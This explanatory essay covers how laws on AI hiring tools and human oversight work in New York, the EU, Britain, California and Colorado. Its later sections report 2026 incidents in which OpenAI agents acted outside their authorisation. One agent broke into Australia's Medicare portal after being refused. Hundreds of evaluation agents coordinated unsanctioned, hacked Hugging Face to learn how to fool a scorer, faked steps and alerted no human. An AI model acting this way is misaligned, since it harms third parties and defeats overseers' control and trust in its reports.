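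For tools that give scores, the auditor instead finds the median score of all the applicants and compares how often each group scores above it. This can miss a disparity among the top candidates, the ones employers usually want. If 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and 80 of them are men, then 8% of the men and 2% of the women get an interview. A ratio based on interviews would be 0.25.

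The auditor also has to compare combinations of sex and race. In the department's invented example of a "culture fit" score, the ratio is 0.82 for all women but 0.33 for Asian women. The second figure is based on 12 people, three of whom scored above the median. One more high scorer would have raised it to 0.44, so the results of small employers' audits can vary a lot by chance. The law doesn't require any comparison by age or disability, so an audit could miss a tool that rejected nearly everyone over 40, as Mobley suspects Workday's did.

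### Who published an audit

*Null Compliance* (2024) examined 391 employers and found only 18 posted audits and 13 posted notices to candidates. Some of the other employers may have had no such software, some may have broken the law, and some may have decided that their software didn't count. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) says employers have "unfettered discretion" to decide whether the law covers them. An outsider can't tell from an employer's website which explanation applies.

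The published audits probably give too favourable a picture as well. Consumer Reports' *New Research* says most of them met the federal rule of thumb, although forthcoming research suggested that many hiring tools don't. The researchers inferred that employers were posting good results and withholding bad ones. A company's lawyers might well advise withholding a bad audit, since it could help rejected applicants sue.

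The fines ought to change that calculation, because each day of unaudited use is a separate violation, with a maximum penalty of $500 for the first and $1,500 for each later one. A year would cost up to $546,500, more than iTutorGroup paid to settle its age discrimination case. But the city can only fine violations it knows about. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department relied on complaints, yet 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. It had found one problem in the 32 published audits it checked, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

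The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and its new commissioner, Sam Levine, has been more aggressive. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that he has set up a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. In October 2026 the department proposed a rule that would stop companies from avoiding liability under the city's consumer laws by blaming technology they used. Air Canada lost its chatbot case on the same principle, but the proposed rule doesn't cover hiring.

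### When a person decides

Better enforcement won't help with tools that fall outside the law. Local Law 144 applies only if a tool "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. Under the department's rule, a tool does so only if it meets one of three tests: the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached by other means. The City of New York's first draft of the rule used the phrase "overrule or modify", but the department later dropped "modify", so a score that only shifts a recruiter's opinion no longer meets the third test.

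An employer could avoid coverage by the law by giving the software's score 40% of the weight, a recruiter's impression 40% and a writing test 20%, because the score wouldn't outweigh every other criterion. The score would still decide between any two applicants who do equally well on the rest. If the recruiter sees the score before she forms her impression, her impression may largely repeat it, and the software may in effect determine up to 80% of the result, though the formal weights would still keep the tool outside the law.

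The law firm Fisher Phillips writes in *New York lawmakers aim to close loopholes NYC's AI bias audit law* that employers whose managers play the predominant role "can properly note that they are not covered". The firm is right about the rule, and employers whose managers really do decide have a fair claim to different treatment, but nobody checks whether they do. A recruiter's role in the decision could keep a tool outside New York's law and still leave the tool's vendor open to a discrimination claim, since the judge in Mobley's case held that taking part in a decision can be enough.

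### A score that counts as the decision

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a similar weakness, because its protections against automated decisions don't seem to apply if an employee clicks "reject". Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. Companies can still automate such decisions if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When they rely on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, explain their view and contest the result.

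The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that loophole in December 2023, in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA for an explanation. The company disclosed the score and outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

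The court held that producing a score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. It accepted the German court's finding that a bad score led to a refusal in almost every case. The court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because SCHUFA could explain the score but wouldn't have to, and the lender would have to give an explanation without having the information to do so. Eric Loomis faced much the same gap when he challenged his COMPAS score.

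The judgment's test is what usually happens after the score arrives, which is harder to disguise than the weight a company says it gives the score. The judgment doesn't specify how often a lender or employer must follow scores before it "draws strongly" on them. An employer whose recruiters reject 99% of the applicants a tool rates "low" seems clearly to meet the test. The answer is less clear at 70%, particularly if the tool is good and most of those applicants were unsuitable. A regulator would want to know what happened to the applicants whom the tool had rated wrongly.

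The court also limited the use of trade secrecy in a 2025 case about the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month, and the court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had used her data. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see; there was no equivalent procedure in Loomis.

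### Provider and deployer

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides duties between the developer, which it calls the provider, and the deployer. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" uses, which include filtering job applications, deciding on promotions and dismissals, and helping judges interpret facts and apply the law.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on its output), interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs.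 An employer must tell its workers before it uses such a system on them.

The division makes sense, because only the provider can build an override and it is up to the deployer to give somebody the time to use it. It also lets each blame the other. If a recruiter approves 400 rejections in an afternoon, the provider can point to the override button and the employer can point to the lack of a safe pace in the instructions. An investigator could probably settle that dispute with the logs. Breaches can cost either company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small firms.

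For hiring tools, the EU AI Act lets providers assess their own compliance, whereas New York City requires an outside auditor. But it is harder to avoid the Act's duties than New York's by adding a nominal human reviewer. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a human decision, but not any system that profiles people, as a tool that ranks applicants does.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and justice. The Act doesn't apply to systems that armed forces use exclusively for military purposes, so it won't give officers who choose bombing targets the right to training on automation bias that it will give recruiters. Its preamble says international law is better suited to regulating those systems, but the governments negotiating in Geneva haven't yet agreed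 on a binding instrument.

### What a defective product doesn't cover

The EU's new Product Liability Directive provides compensation for some harms, which an audit or a human reviewer does not. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. The manufacturer is liable for damage from a defect without proof that it was careless, and a court can order it to disclose evidence. If the technology's complexity makes it excessively difficult for the victim to prove the defect or that it caused the damage, the court can presume either one once the victim has shown that it is likely.

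The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data, except for property and data that people use only for work. If a driverless car killed a pedestrian in Europe because its software failed to brake, her family could claim against the manufacturer without proving what its engineers knew. But the directive doesn't cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial loss. An applicant whom a hiring tool wrongly rejects has usually lost only a chance of earning money, so she would need to rely on equality law or the GDPR. The European Commission proposed a second directive to make fault easier to prove in other AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

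### Britain, California and Colorado

Britain rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision depended on profiling. The Act also relaxed the rules, so companies can now automate most significant decisions if they inform the person affected and let her object, contest the result and get a human to intervene. An employer with a nominal reviewer must therefore provide these safeguards, but can usually keep automating its decisions. Stricter rules apply mainly to sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

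California's "No Robo Bosses Act", which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, covers people who already have a job. Newsom had vetoed a wider bill in 2025, objecting to "unfocused notification requirements", as Elletson (2025) reports in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*. From July 2027, the act bars employers from disciplining or dismissing anyone by relying solely on an automated system. If an employer relies on the system "primarily", a word the act leaves undefined, a person must corroborate the decision, according to the National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*. If that person can't, the employer may not use the system's output.

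Requiring corroboration is more demanding than requiring approval. Under this law, a reviewer who finds no evidence either way has to stop the dismissal, whereas the Patriot's automatic mode let an attack go ahead if the operator did nothing. The law's weakness is that the reviewer may rely on the same data the system used instead of other evidence, such as personnel files. The National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that reads timecards and flags an employee as chronically absent, when her file shows that she was on protected leave. A reviewer who checked only the timecards would confirm the mistake.

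Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required companies to assess and manage the risk of algorithmic discrimination in hiring, lending and other important decisions, but it never took effect. Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* reports that Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law in April 2026 and the US Justice Department joined the challenge. The state agreed to hold off enforcement and replaced the law with a narrower one in May.

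The replacement law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the enforcement stay covers it too. Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026) explains that, if the law survives, someone refused a job partly because of such a tool will be able to get an explanation within 30 days, correct the data and ask for "meaningful human review". The law also bars contracts in which one company promises to cover another's liability for a discriminatory tool. This is useful because a vendor with enough bargaining power could otherwise pass the whole cost to employers who can't inspect its software.

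The laws differ most clearly in an ordinary case, where a tool rates an applicant "low" and a recruiter glances at the application and rejects it. The answers in the table are inferences, since no court has applied all these rules to such a case.

| Law | Does it apply to this rejection? |
|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Only if the rating outweighs every other criterion or overrules a conclusion reached in another way |
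| GDPR, after SCHUFA | Probably, if "low" ratings nearly always lead to rejection |
| EU AI Act | Yes, from December 2027 |
| Britain's 2025 Act | Yes, if a glance isn't meaningful involvement |
| California's 2026 act | No, because it covers only discipline and dismissal |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Yes, if the rating materially influenced the decision and the state can enforce the law |

### People who followed a biased tool

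Most of these laws assume that a person who properly reviews a machine's decisions will correct its mistakes. One reason to doubt this is that some bail judges made worse predictions when they overrode an algorithm. Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington tested the assumption for hiring in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025).

In one experiment, 528 people recruited online chose candidates for 16 occupations, some high-status and some low-status. In each round, participants saw five résumés and picked three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic, all four equally qualified. The fifth was unqualified, included to disguise the purpose of the study. Names and details such as membership of a student association indicated race. Participants chose either without advice or with recommendations from a simulated AI that was neutral, moderately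 biased towards one race, or severely biased towards one.

Without AI advice, or with neutral advice, people chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, people favoured the same group in up to 90% of cases. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant could still be influenced by them. Real tools can be biased enough for this to matter. According to *BiasLab* (2026), an earlier study by Wilson and Aylin Caliskan found that language models screening résumés favoured names associated with white people in 85% of cases.

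Online participants had nothing at stake, and a recruiter who has to work with the person she hires might be more careful. Participants also had little reason to resist the AI's choice, because the four main candidates were equally good.

Each choice in the experiment was defensible on its own, and the discrimination appeared only when Wilson and colleagues added up more than 1,500 rounds. This points to a problem for laws that require a human reviewer, because a conscientious recruiter who reviews one application at a time may have no mistake to find. An audit can detect the pattern, but New York's law does not require one if the recruiter's involvement puts the tool outside its scope.

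### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies and sorted them into three types. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some require human involvement to be meaningful. Green argues against all three because research gives little reason to think people can provide the oversight these policies rely on. People struggle to judge how accurate an algorithm is, defer to bad advice, and override good advice in ways that can add bias.

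Green concludes that requiring oversight can do more harm than good. The requirement makes a flawed tool seem safe enough to adopt, so an agency never has to show that the tool should be used in the decision at all. After something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who was supposed to catch it. This is Elish's moral crumple zone, except that here a law puts the official in it.

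The *Loomis* ruling supports the first part of this argument. The court allowed a tool that nobody had validated for Wisconsin, largely because judges could disagree with it. It is less certain that oversight rules generally cause agencies to adopt bad tools. Some agencies would buy them anyway to save money, and without the rules a person with a wrong score might have nobody to complain to.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm before adopting it, and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The proposal would also need public review and approval. Green was writing about government. A private employer has no electorate to consult, but a regulator could still ask it for evidence that its oversight works.

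### Reviewers who did catch mistakes

The best reply to Green comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers see a risk score for each case when deciding which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, found that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. These were trained people making real decisions, and they could compare the score with other information, including what the caller had told them and the family's records. The officers who approved Lavender's targets reportedly made almost no such comparison.

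Redesigning the task can help too. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to make their own choice first, wait before the advice appeared, or ask for it. They followed wrong advice less often than people who simply saw the advice with an explanation, but still followed it too often. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, which may discourage vendors from building them.

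The University of Washington team tried an intervention closer to training, a test of participants' unconscious associations between race and status. Participants who took it before they started were 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job. The gain was modest compared with the effect of the biased advice, and the experiment measured it immediately afterwards. The effect of an annual course for recruiters may fade during the year.

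Green is right that a law shouldn't assume people can oversee algorithms, though he is wrong if he means that they can't. People did better when they had independent information, had enough time and formed a judgement before seeing the machine's answer, but all of these use up time that the software was meant to save. Reading 1,000 applications for five minutes each takes about 83 hours. An employer could instead have recruiters read a random 50 without the ratings, which takes a little over four hours, and then put some deliberately wrong ratings among the rest to see how many the recruiters catch. None of these laws expressly requires an employer to measure this.

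## AI agents that acted outside their authorisation in 2026

An AI agent on a long task may take thousands of steps without anyone approving any of them, so people control it mainly through the instructions they give it and the systems they let it reach. In 2026, agents made by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, went beyond their instructions and the systems they were allowed to reach. Without being told to, one opened non-public files on an Australian government website in June, and hundreds broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July. These are the nearest real cases to autonomy in intent, though most of what the agents did still served a goal that people had given them.

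### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was measuring how well several models could exploit flaws in software. In ExploitGym, the test it used, each agent gets a program with a particular flaw and must use that flaw to capture a "flag", a secret string that proves it succeeded. The instructions made clear that no other route counted. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, and it had reduced the usual safeguards to see what the models could do.

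Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI disclosed in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on these found a way to leave messages for one another on OpenAI's own systems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, two of whom work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, where they ran commands on the company's servers and obtained credentials and some private data. Roughly 95% of the agents came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

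Most of the agents had already obtained their flag by working out how to generate it. But they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that an automated scorer would also check how they got the flag. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

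OpenAI's account gives more weight to agents looking up solutions online. Wijk and colleagues used software to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak. About 60 were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30 were mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' records. The disagreement matters to engineers who want to prevent a repeat, but both groups were trying to pass a test by cheating.

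OpenAI listed four patterns behind the behaviour: cheating for reward, persisting with impossible tasks, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. It also found that complicated forms of cheating became more common while it trained the research model, and that the training reinforced them.

### The Medicare portal

In the June case, OpenAI had given an agent a much more ordinary task, researching public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. Early on 19 June, local time, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It read parts of the portal's internal files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence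 that the agent had reached patients' records.

An OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare web portal after the portal had refused some of its requests. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". He and his deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact minor. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) suggests this could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

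### A new goal or an unexpected means

The Medicare agent doesn't seem to have changed its goal. It was looking for health statistics both when it started and when it broke in. Getting past the refusal was an intermediate goal, as was the deletion that Amazon's coding agent chose as a way to fix a defect.

The Hugging Face case is harder because OpenAI had given those agents two different goals. Their written goal was to capture the flag through a particular flaw, but training had rewarded them for getting a passing score. If a task was impossible, nothing the agents did at Hugging Face could achieve the written goal, so the attack must have been a means to the score. Fortune (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the models were acting "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem", which blurs the two goals, because the agents were trying to appear to have solved it. OpenAI had given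 them that goal too, but by accident, much as a developer does when it trains a hiring tool to find people who resemble past employees.

It is also doubtful that the means were unforeseen. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI says that in late May one of its teams noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet.

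The best evidence that the agents developed a new goal is that some gave up their own tasks to help others. They volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail but might show the rest how to cheat. One wrote that the group had "diverged" from its original task. Castelfranchi allowed that what an agent first pursues as a means can become an end, and helping the group may have become one. Even so, the goal probably had a human source. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised cooperation grew out of training that taught agents to work together.

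Many agents wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. One hesitated to run unauthorised code but went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It treated the message as authorisation, although the other agent had no authority to give it. The rule that delegates in Geneva negotiated for weapons would have required a person to intervene before the target changed, but in this case no person knew of the request. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none did so.

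### Testing for intention

Phrases such as "the agents wanted" are based on what the agents wrote while working, and that may not be what caused their behaviour. Some computer scientists have proposed definitions of intention that don't depend on an agent's own description of its motives. In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues define an intended outcome by asking whether the agent would have acted differently if that outcome were already guaranteed. Put simply, let π be the course of action that the agent chose, π′ any alternative, and U the value of the result to the agent. The agent intended outcome X if, for some π′,

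E[U | π′, with X guaranteed] ≥ E[U | π].

Suppose an agent values a pass at 100 and the effort of attacking Hugging Face at −5. Its chance of passing is 1% if it knows nothing about the scorer and 30% if it knows how the scorer works, which it would learn from the attack. Attacking is worth 25 and not attacking is worth 1. If somebody guaranteed the agent the information, not attacking would be worth 30, so it wouldn't attack. It therefore attacked in order to get the information. If Hugging Face were instead going to suffer the same damage anyway, not attacking would still be worth only 1, so the agent would still attack. By this definition, it didn't intend the damage, even if it foresaw it.

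To find out whether the agents had acquired a new goal, researchers would have to guarantee them a pass and see whether they kept attacking. An agent that stopped would have been working for its score, while one that carried on for its peers would have had another goal. The agents that kept going for days after getting the flag don't show that they had another goal, because they thought the flag wasn't enough to pass.

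The sacrifices are ambiguous for a similar reason. Many of the volunteers expected the scorer to disqualify them anyway, so they had little to lose. One that still had a very large budget hesitated, then agreed, reasoning that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero". Another removed one of its own experiments because it might have made the agent fail. This suggests the agents gave some weight to helping others, but mostly when doing so put little at risk.

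Rerunning the agents with a guaranteed pass might settle the question, but Wijk and colleagues couldn't query the research model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. The records also have gaps, and about 7% of the transcripts contained steps that agents had faked while testing ways to deceive the scorer. There was far too much material for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

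A related definition, from *Discovering Agents* (2022) by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, treats an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A mouse that learns that the cheese has moved will take another path, whereas a landmine explodes under the same weight whether or not that achieves anything. OpenAI's agents seem to meet this definition. The one that had been coordinating much of the cheating turned away from Hugging Face when the site turned out to have no visible connection to the programs in the test. This is only an observation, though, and applying the definition properly requires changing the circumstances and comparing the behaviour. Like Dennett's approach, the definition also leaves open who supplied the goal.

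### Cheating by stating a goal

OpenAI's instructions prohibited what the agents did. But someone who wanted an agent to cheat could give it a goal without specifying the method. Nils Köbis and colleagues tested how people use that freedom in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), which reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants.

In the main task, participants rolled a die and earned more for reporting a higher number, so they had an incentive to lie. Some reported their own rolls, while others had a machine report for them. The way they instructed the machine had a large effect on honesty.

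| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person | About 95% |
| Through a machine, by writing explicit rules | About 75% |
| Through a machine, by choosing the data it learned from | About 50% |
| Through a machine, by setting a goal | 12–16% |

People who wrote rules had to specify which number the machine should report for each roll, so cheating meant explicitly entering a false number. People who set a goal instead turned a dial between maximising accuracy and maximising profit, and could get the same money without telling the machine to report a five as a six. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference a little, because a dial also makes it tempting to choose a middle setting, and people who do so may not think of it as lying.

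Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions in ordinary language to human agents and AI models. When the instructions told them to cheat outright on die rolls, the humans complied 42% of the time and the models 93%. In a tax-reporting game, the figures were 26% and 61%. Human subordinates therefore partly protect against a dishonest boss, and replacing them with software weakens that protection. The most effective remedy was an explicit ban on cheating in the user's own instructions, but a user who wants to cheat has no reason to add one.

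An employer could use an agent in the same way. He might tell it to cut the cost of sick leave by a fifth, and later say truthfully that he never told it to reject applicants with gaps in their work history. Because his instructions would contain no evidence of intent, an investigator would have to look at what the employer knew about how these agents usually meet such targets, and at what he did when he saw the results.

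### Who answered for the breaches

OpenAI had built the model, chosen the test and run the agents, so it was the developer, deployer and operator. That made it much easier to identify who was accountable than in the Patriot or Workday cases. The company admitted that the July incident "should never have occurred". It also disclosed that its monitoring system wasn't running on these tests, and that the system's current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

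OpenAI was slower to tell Australia. Its security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August but reported it only on 10 September, in an email to an inbox for public tip-offs. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, didn't see the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company's head, Sam Altman, had declined to appear. Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts before reporting the breach. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI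 hadn't reported it. By then the company had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

In the United States, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach in September. Later that month an official of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. That investigation reportedly began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. Neither inquiry is known to have led to a penalty.

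No one has faced charges in Australia either. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police hadn't opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. It also says the agent broke no current law, although no court has considered the question. Prosecution would be difficult because Australia's Criminal Code makes unauthorised access to restricted data an offence only if a person intends the access and knows it is unauthorised. The agent's written reasoning might come close to showing both, but the agent isn't a person, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI intended the breach.

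On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review, whose full report remains secret. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) reports that he plans a regulator with power to impose significant penalties, and legislation in 2027 that would require companies to report such breaches. Ministers will also consider a new offence. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that a company would commit it if a model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had failed "to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) summarises another recommendation, to explore legal protection for companies that report promptly. The two could conflict, because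 a company that fears prosecution has a reason not to report a breach, while generous protection would let it escape the consequences by reporting one.

### Judging people by an objective standard

The proposed Australian offence resembles an idea in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), by the American legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin. They argue that AI programs have no intentions, so laws that require a guilty state of mind don't work well when a program causes the harm. They would judge the people and companies who design, deploy and use the program by objective standards, such as reasonable care to reduce the risk. Negligence law already does this, so a driver who hits a cyclist can't escape liability by proving that he meant well. Ayres and Balkin also argue that using an AI agent in place of a human one shouldn't lower anyone's duty of care.

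This approach suits the Hugging Face case. A court could ask why OpenAI gave agents tasks that might be impossible, with no safe way to give up, and why it left its monitoring off after one of its teams had seen the warning signs. The court wouldn't need to decide whether 700 agents wanted information, solutions or each other's approval. OpenAI would have trouble showing reasonable care on the published facts. The Medicare case is less clear, because using the internet was part of the agent's task.

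A program can meet Ward and colleagues' definition of intention without being conscious, which challenges the premise that programs have no intentions. But the proposal doesn't depend on that premise, because courts can hold a company to a standard of care whether or not its agent had intentions, just as they can when an employee had them.

A more serious objection is that an objective standard treats a careless person and a cunning one alike. Someone who sets the dial to maximum profit because he hopes the machine will lie has done something worse than someone who didn't think about it, yet under a test of reasonable care alone, both are negligent. The standard should therefore add to the existing law on intent, so that prosecutors can still prove fraud where possible. Someone would also have to define reasonable care for machines whose abilities change every few months, and the standard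 compensates nobody if a company takes every reasonable precaution and its agent still does harm. Strict liability would cover those victims, but it would also make companies pay for accidents they couldn't have prevented.

### Making the agent a legal person

Others would hold the AI itself accountable. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. The Commission didn't adopt the idea. The proposal isn't absurd, since companies are legal persons without being conscious or human. An AI with legal personality could hold money or insurance, and a victim could sue it without working out which of several firms was at fault.

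In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that future AI systems should be able to own property, make contracts and bring claims for damages. They expect these systems to have goals that conflict with ours, and worry that without legal rights the systems would have little to lose by turning on us. They think these rights would make continued trade with people worth more to the systems than conflict. Their argument concerns systems that are autonomous in the sense of having lasting goals of their own.

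Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant had already objected to legal personhood for AI in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017), because people could use artificial persons to shield themselves from liability. A company could give its agent a small fund, let it take large risks, and tell the victims to sue the agent when the fund ran out. Air Canada tried a version of this when it called its chatbot a separate legal entity. Lawmakers could require adequate insurance and keep the company liable too, but the agent's personhood would then add little, because the victim could sue the company.

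It is also unclear who the legal person would have been in July, when about 700 agents were running on two models and most of them stopped within days. A fine would have no effect on an agent whose run had ended, and the threat of one might not deter an agent prepared to end its own run to help the others. Companies respond to fines because the people who own and run them lose money or their jobs.

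Legal personhood makes more sense for a system that has no owner, such as one that has copied itself onto machines around the world and earns its own income. A victim would then have no company to sue, and an account in the system's name might be the only source of compensation. But a court could seize that money without recognising the system as a person, much as it can order a ship to be forfeited. Whoever released the system would still have to explain why they did so.
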